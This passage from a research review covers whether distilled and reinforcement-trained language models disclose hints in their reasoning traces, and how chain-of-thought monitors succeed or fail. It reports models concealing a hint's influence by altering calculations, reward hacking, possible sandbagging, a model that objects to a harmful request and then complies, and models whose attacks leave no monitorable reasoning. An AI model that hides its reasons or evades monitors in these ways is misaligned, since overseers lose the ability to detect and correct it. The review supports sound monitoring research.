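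| | Pretrained | SFT | Preference tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Concealment, corrected for chance | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Following above the no-hint rate, with a trace | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| The same, answering immediately | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Concealing traces that still name the metadata | – | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

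After SFT, the model followed the hint most often and acknowledged it most openly. In about half of the transcripts, it worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata gave a different one, and switched to that. One trace ends with "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why".

Preference tuning made the model follow the hint less but conceal its influence more. The model often hid the conflict by changing a constant or dropping a minus sign until the calculation produced the hinted option (42% of transcripts), or by reinterpreting the question so that the option became correct (63%, with some overlap). Claude, Anthropic's model, estimated these shares, and Dhoot checked them against his own reading.

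RLVR again reduced following, but the small fall in concealment was not statistically significant. A smaller test on 60 GPQA questions, with ten runs per question, showed a similar pattern.

Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate number of runs per 100 in which the model followed a hint silently or openly. After SFT, it followed about 8 hints silently and 11 openly. After preference tuning, it followed about 9 silently and 6 openly, so the silent share rose mainly because open cases became rarer. After RLVR, there were about 5 of each. The finished model therefore hid a hint's influence in fewer runs than the SFT model did, but it was no more likely to admit the influence when it followed a hint.

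### The pretrained model's high concealment

The pretrained model's concealment of 0.78 is weak evidence that it was hiding its reasons. The model had not learned to answer questions in a set format, so Dhoot and colleagues had to present each question as part of a document of worked solutions. In 85% of the concealing runs, it rambled for up to tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, without engaging with the metadata. In 9% it answered first and wrote the reasoning afterwards. In the remaining 6% it wrote no reasoning, so it did not acknowledge the hint, but it did not misrepresent its reasons either.

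The model also picked the hinted option only 4 percentage points more often with the hint than without it, so most of its apparent hint-following was probably coincidence. The large fall in concealment from pretraining to SFT therefore mostly reflects the model learning to write a relevant trace before its answer, and does not show that copying traces stopped it from hiding the hint's influence.

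### What counts as an admission

The comparison between the later stages depends on what the judge counts as disclosure. Of the traces that Gemini counted as concealing, 48% still named the metadata after SFT and 76% did after RLVR. Dhoot found that the RLVR model often cited the success rate instead of the field with the answer. If any mention of the metadata counted as disclosure, the model would have hidden about 22% of the hints it followed after SFT, 25% after preference tuning and 12% after RLVR, which would make the RLVR model the most open of the four.

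The judge's instructions leave unclear which count is better. They list mentioning the metadata as an example of referring to the planted answer, so arguably at least some of these traces should have counted as disclosing it. But a reader who learns only that a question has a 73% success rate would not know that the prompt supplied an answer.

The wording of the hint also matters. In *Lie to Me*, the closely related OLMo 3.1 model acknowledged 81% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with about half for the finished model here, though that experiment used more explicit hints and a different judge. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement in 90% of OLMo 3.1's reasoning traces but only 1% of its final replies.

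### Other tests of the same stages

Preference tuning also reduced openness in an experiment on summaries. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether their main claim agreed with the model's beliefs. They measured how much less often the model reported the claim accurately, or with a clearly separate disclaimer, when it conflicted with those beliefs. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this gap grew from 5.0 points after SFT to 11.3 after preference tuning. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, another open model, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2. RLVR reversed only part of the increase.

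After SFT, 6.2% of Tulu 3's summaries of safety-related documents reversed the document's claim without indicating the change. After preference tuning, 46.9% did. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalised models for repeating harmful claims. That would not explain the result for the OLMo 3 reasoning model, whose preference pairs ranked responses by the quality of their reasoning. Those pairs may have favoured clean derivations over traces that include admissions of confusion, but nobody has tested this.

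*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model agreed with users' views more than twice as often after preference tuning, and that RLVR did not undo the change. The drop in hint-following that Dhoot and colleagues found after preference tuning may therefore apply only to hints in metadata.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure, testing whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. For example, if the explanation gives high blood pressure as the reason for a diagnosis, the predictor would expect a different diagnosis for a patient with normal blood pressure. Results for the OLMo 3 checkpoints suggest that explanations become more useful for these predictions during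 post-training. This does not contradict the concealment results, because a model could explain its ordinary criteria better while still leaving out an improper influence such as a leaked answer.

### Disclosure as reinforcement learning continues

The OLMo 3 study tests the model before and after RLVR, but not during it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tracks disclosure during training. It adds six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU and GPQA, including a user's opinion, an answer key in metadata and leaked grading code. When the models used a hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

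In a model trained with rewards based only on outcomes, disclosure rose early and then levelled off, an improvement that *Lie to Me* describes as modest. There is no obvious reason for disclosure to keep rising, because the reward doesn't depend on the trace and any gain is a side effect.

They also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how training scores its answers. Reinforcement learning made the model use the hints more, but the model mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. A rate that stays low shows only that the model did not become more open as it used the hints more. *Lie to Me* draws a stronger conclusion and sees it as a sign that such training actively separates behaviour from stated reasoning.

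The percentages are for models from early 2025, and they are uncertain even for those models. *Lie to Me* put DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate at 74.8%, compared with the 39% reported by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the original test on 30 models and could not reproduce the R1 figures either. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, R1 appeared to disclose far more than originally reported, but when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the result was close to the original. Trends within one experiment are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the judge stays the same throughout.

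All 30 models still followed wrong hints at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5 acknowledged the wrong hints it followed fairly often, but the newer GPT-5.6 models rarely did. OpenAI shows only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements. Every model also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 points, or 19 after Redwood removed questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint. Tests that use only wrong hints, like the one on OLMo 3, may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge correct hints.

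### A newer measurement during training

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked disclosure through 800 steps of RLVR. They started from two models that had already copied long reasoning traces, Qwen3-4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. Another model read the traces and tried to tell which answers a hint had influenced. Its score was

$$g^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity},$$

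where sensitivity is the share of influenced answers it caught and specificity is the share of other answers it correctly left alone. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

The table shows the gains for different kinds of training problems, averaged over both models. In instruction-following problems, the reply must meet stated constraints.

| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
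|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

This resembles the early rise and plateau that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. The method exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because the first column compares the starting score with the best one in the next 300 steps. If scores fluctuate, the best of several will usually beat the first even when nothing has improved. The second column compares later scores with that peak, which is harder to beat. The differences between kinds of problems are more informative and suggest that the training data matters more than the length of training.

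Better performance did not reliably bring better disclosure, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. The performance gains do not seem to come from heavier use of the reasoning. As performance rose, the model tended to put less attention on the trace when writing the answer, and more on the prompt when writing both the trace and the answer. Attention is the weight a transformer gives to earlier tokens, and it is only a rough guide to what an answer depends on. Xiong and colleagues also altered the conclusions of traces and measured how well the answers followed them. In Qwen3-4B, this measure largely rose and fell with the disclosure scores. In the DeepSeek-R1 student, the link varied by subject.

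The OLMo 3 results show more directly that a model's use of its reasoning can change without a measurable change in candour. After preference tuning, writing a trace raised hint-following by 2 points compared with answering immediately. After RLVR, writing a trace lowered it by 13 points, yet concealment in the cases where the model still followed the hint did not change significantly. Part of that shift came from the immediate answers, which followed the hint more often after RLVR than before, but the finished model's reasoning still did more to protect it from the hint. Together with the puzzle and maths experiments, in which RLVR sometimes made answers depend more on the trace, these results support the limited conclusion that reinforcement learning can make a model use its reasoning more without making that reasoning more open about what influenced it.

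Neither Dhoot and colleagues nor Chen, Benton and colleagues varied whether the model could follow its training traces, so their results cannot show whether copying reasoning it cannot follow makes a model less likely to disclose what influenced its answer. Xiong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning, but the DeepSeek-R1 student had copied the same traces in both cases. Its average disclosure score was 0.39 after training on maths problems it usually solved and 0.21 after training on problems it solved in half of its attempts or fewer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the harder problems produced too few successes to reinforce.

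## What a safety monitor can learn from copied reasoning

A reasoning trace that leaves out a hint can still help a safety monitor, which has to recognise misconduct but not reconstruct every influence on an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning trace and flags anything suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely.

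### What the monitor assumes

The monitor's developer assumes that the reasoning behind a harmful act appears in the model's trace, and that the words there mean what they would mean if a person had written them. These assumptions have often held. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack". They suggest that monitoring works because models have to write down their reasoning to succeed at some tasks and tend to do so anyway on others. Nobody knows how much each of these has contributed to monitoring's success so far.

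Their case rests partly on how developers train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward a model for keeping bad intentions out of its trace. SFT on a teacher's traces loses this advantage because it trains the student on every token of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the trace directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, can make it a worse record of how the model decides. Copying creates a similar problem because it teaches the student to write like its teacher, candid remarks included, whatever the student is about to do.

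Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity fragile because traces could drift away from readable English as reinforcement learning scales up, and because new architectures could let models reason at length without writing anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on behalf of the industry and recommends developing standards for measuring how well monitoring works.

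### When success requires written work

In a transformer, information can return from later layers to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes. Since the number of layers is fixed, a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning. This is the basis of the necessity argument: if a model does a task it cannot do without written work, that work must be in the text. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

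The argument applies only when the student succeeds, and a student that copied reasoning out of its reach will often fail. If it writes "47 × 86 = 3982", it may be unable to multiply, or it may be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). A monitor can't tell which from the error alone. A student can also succeed by a different method, so it may not need every step of the trace even if the teacher did. For example, the student that writes two false equations still finds the right remainder through a shortcut.

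A developer can estimate the student's own need by comparing its accuracy with and without a trace. If writing a trace never spoils an answer the student could have given directly, then

$$\text{share of successes that needed a trace} \;\ge\; \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}.$$

On the analytical law-school questions, the 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% with a reasoning trace and 37% without, so at least 54% of its correct answers needed the trace. The same calculation gives 78% on CommonsenseQA, but the student was probably only unused to answering those questions immediately. Replacing the trace with unrelated text of the same length would help show whether the student needs the reasoning or is only unused to answering without a trace.

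A reader may be unable to recover the content even when the student needs it, and the sufficiency measure is meant to detect such cases. In the grade-school experiments of Puduppully and colleagues, a model seemed to store useful results in a jumble of words and numbers.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more basic gap in the argument by applying a similar subtraction to influences on the answer. Suppose a model reaches a certain diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt includes some fact about the patient, and in 40% when it doesn't. When the fact is included, it then influences at least 10 of every 50 such diagnoses, or 20%. If only 2% of the traces behind those diagnoses mention the fact's influence, the paper's score is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means the traces mention the influence at least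 as often as this minimum.

The next analysis covered only cases where the model would give the answer less than 1% of the time without a reasoning trace, so it could not have settled on the answer beforehand. On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Sex is a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, so omitting it is not misconduct, but an improper influence could go unmentioned in the same way.

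Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen with another medical example. A model may need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, yet take account of the patient's age in a single pass through its layers. The patient's age can then influence the answer without appearing in the trace, even though the task requires written work. A monitor can rely on the necessity argument only if the misconduct itself requires written work. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when the behavior being monitored takes the model many consecutive steps, but they did not test this.

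### Predicting harmful responses from copied traces

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested monitors on five models trained to copy reasoning. Three were versions of s1.1, which was trained on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces on science and mathematics. The other two were the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Chan and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, then cut each trace after every sentence and had the model respond from that point. An automated judge labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the monitors had to predict that label from the request and the trace.

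The text monitors included strong language models, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, and ModernBERT, a smaller language model that they fine-tuned for the task. The linear probe used the model's activations at the end of the last sentence. Chan and colleagues scored each method by

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of "safe" predictions that were correct and recall is the share of safe responses that the monitor identified. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, on a set of 313 harmful requests called StrongReject.

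| | s1.1-7B | s1.1-14B | s1.1-32B | R1 student, Qwen 7B | R1 student, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27 | 14 | 45 | 23 | 26 |
| ModernBERT | 44 | 30 | 42 | 26 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 43 | 52 | 44 | 38 |
| Harmful-content classifier | 52 | 47 | 66 | 44 | 52 |
| Linear probe | 69 | 55 | 75 | 56 | 58 |

Chan and colleagues report that the probe beat the best alternative by 13 points on average. They attribute most of its lead over the text classifiers to what they call performative traces, in which the reasoning consistently contradicts the eventual response. In one example, s1.1 writes that a request is illegal and that it should not answer, then gives the instructions anyway. This fault differs from continuing to write after the answer is settled, because here the text points to the wrong outcome.

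Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 traces and did no better. The probe, trained on 100 examples, outscored both them and GPT-4.1 on the same test. Annotators who could study those 100 examples averaged 52, and those who could not averaged 57, a small difference given how few annotators there were. Some relied on the length of the trace or on words like "illegal", which were poor guides. One estimated that studying the examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

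The probe's advantage depends partly on the measure. Chan and colleagues also scored how well each method ranked the responses, without a fixed cutoff between safe and unsafe. On this measure, a classifier that read the text one paragraph at a time matched or beat the probe for both R1 students (53.2 against 52.7 for the Qwen student, 61.1 against 54.2 for the Llama student). F1 scores alone may therefore understate how informative these two models' text is.

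Cutting traces short may also have created some contradictions, since a model interrupted halfway might have changed course later. It probably did not create all of them, because the performative traces contradicted the response consistently as they went on. Some contradictions may also have arisen because s1.1 copied science and maths traces that lead to answers, which could have taught it to answer after deliberating, even when its deliberation favours refusing. Chan and colleagues did not test this. They also had no comparison group of models that learned to reason without copying, so their results show that copied traces can mislead monitors, but not that copying is the reason.

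A probe can't simply replace reading the trace, because it may need retraining when the model's responses change. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a probe for detecting whether a hint had changed the answer scored 0.92 on Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.78 when the model wrote a long trace first, and retraining the probe on such responses raised the score to 0.89.

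The text may also contain useful clues that it doesn't state. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* compared monitors on seven tasks, such as predicting what a model would do next. Simple statistics about which words appeared did better on average than language models that read the traces, though seven tasks is a small sample. Word frequencies can reveal a model's behaviour even if no sentence describes it, but they give a human reviewer little to act on.

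### How to score a monitor

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a general way to score monitors. Their definition of monitorability, as quoted by Bürger and colleagues, is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property can be an influence on the answer, a step in the process (such as using a certain theorem) or an outcome (such as code that cheats). Their score is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. Xiong and colleagues later used the same score to track models through reinforcement learning.

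Xiong and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) that longer traces tended to be more monitorable in tests by Guan and colleagues. They also report that Guan and colleagues saw monitorability rise early in reinforcement learning, then often level off or decline.

When Xiong and colleagues raised the length limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning, the average score of R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model solved slightly more problems. They suspect that the longer limit encouraged rambling.

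Xiong and colleagues' models also scored lower on harder test questions. One might expect the opposite from the necessity argument, since harder questions need more written work. They suggest that when a model cannot reliably derive an answer, it may use a hint without writing out any steps. If so, harder questions make a trace more revealing only when the student can still work out the answers.

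In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their test datasets and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, and added a filter for cases dominated by noise. If a hint barely changes how often a model gives an answer, random variation can look like influence, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that did not exist.

Bürger and colleagues also identify a problem with the specificity half of the score. Experiments with planted hints rarely show that a particular answer was free of influence, so they provide few reliable examples of clean runs. A developer who wants to measure false alarms needs another way to find such runs.

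### Missed misconduct

Copied reasoning can look careful and well-meaning without matching what the model does. For example, s1.1 wrote an objection to a request and then complied with it. A monitor that relies on the objection will let the response through.

Before relying on a clean trace, a developer can compare the model's accuracy with and without reasoning on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If the model succeeds without reasoning, a clean trace is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. If it fails without reasoning, the developer can replace the trace with unrelated text to test whether the model needed the trace's content. The developer can then plant misconduct in test runs and measure how much of it the monitor catches.

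The monitor should read the same kind of text in these tests as it will in use. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* notes that Anthropic's interface returned only summaries of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning. A monitor tested on full traces might do worse on summaries.

### False alarms from borrowed phrases

A teacher working on a programming problem might write "I could just hard-code the expected outputs", reject the idea and solve the problem properly. A student trained on many such traces may learn to write that sentence before honest code. Chan and colleagues found cases of a similar mismatch, in which harmful-looking reasoning came before a safe response.

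Borrowing makes an incriminating phrase weaker evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a run containing the phrase involves cheating is

$$P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{cheat})\,P(\text{cheat})}{P(\text{phrase})}.$$

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs and writes the phrase in 60% of those. If it also writes the phrase in 1% of honest runs, about 38% of the runs containing it involve cheating. If copying raises the phrase's rate in honest runs to 20%, that figure drops to about 3%, even though the model cheats just as often.

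A developer can measure how often the monitor flags honest solutions if something other than the trace can establish that they are honest. For programming tasks, the developer could collect solutions that pass hidden tests and a manual review, then count how many the monitor flags. Searching the teacher's traces for the flagged phrases would show whether the student could have copied them. To test whether a phrase affects what the student does, the developer could delete it from the student's trace and let the student continue.

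Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flagged model can easily try again. It is much less useful when each alarm takes hours of a person's time.

### The wrong explanation of a real fault

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful result and still misidentify its cause. Suppose a student model invents a boiling point and then recommends a dangerous temperature for an experiment. The unhedged false statement looks like a deliberate lie, so the developer might look for hidden goals when the student only lacked a fact. Conversely, preference-tuned OLMo 3 sometimes dropped a minus sign to reach a hinted answer, which a monitor could easily mistake for carelessness.

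Disclosure rates count admissions across many runs, so they can't establish what caused the answer in such cases. To find out, the developer has to change the suspected cause and run the task again. If supplying the correct boiling point makes the recommendation safe, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation. If removing the hint changes the answer, but restoring the minus sign and letting the model continue does not, the missing minus sign did not produce the answer.

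Repeating the original run also helps distinguish a guessed figure from one chosen with a motive. A student that guesses tends to write different figures across attempts, as in Gao's account of imitation. A model with a motive would be more likely to choose figures that lead to the same harmful result. This is only a clue, because a student can repeat the same wrong guess every time.

### How far to rely on the text

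There are good reasons to read traces even when a student copied them. The answers of R1's students often depend on the text in some way, and a person can investigate an alarming sentence more easily than a number from a probe. Some phrases that students copy are also meaningful in the teacher. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden insights in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b occurred almost exclusively in responses where probes showed large shifts in the model's expected answer. But a student may copy "wait" without such a shift, as students in Luo and colleagues' experiment often did.

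In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at changing how they reasoned when told to, which makes deliberate concealment harder. This limit had weakened by the end of the year. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases when its traces ran to about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at its highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, so a monitor that read only the trace would have had nothing to flag. OpenAI's own report on Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, describes a drop in the incriminating information in its traces.

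Models also need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predicted text better at the end of pretraining could do more without a reasoning trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for this link. OpenAI also found that training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its trace. Distillation uses such text, but a student could gain this control without copying steps it cannot follow, and vice versa.

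Developers may be able to train models to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that carry information about its output. This improved monitoring in three models whose traces had become less informative, one of them because it was trained against a monitor. In models with ordinary traces, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses, and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, a model could also earn this reward by stating its response in advance, whether or not the trace gives the real reason for it.
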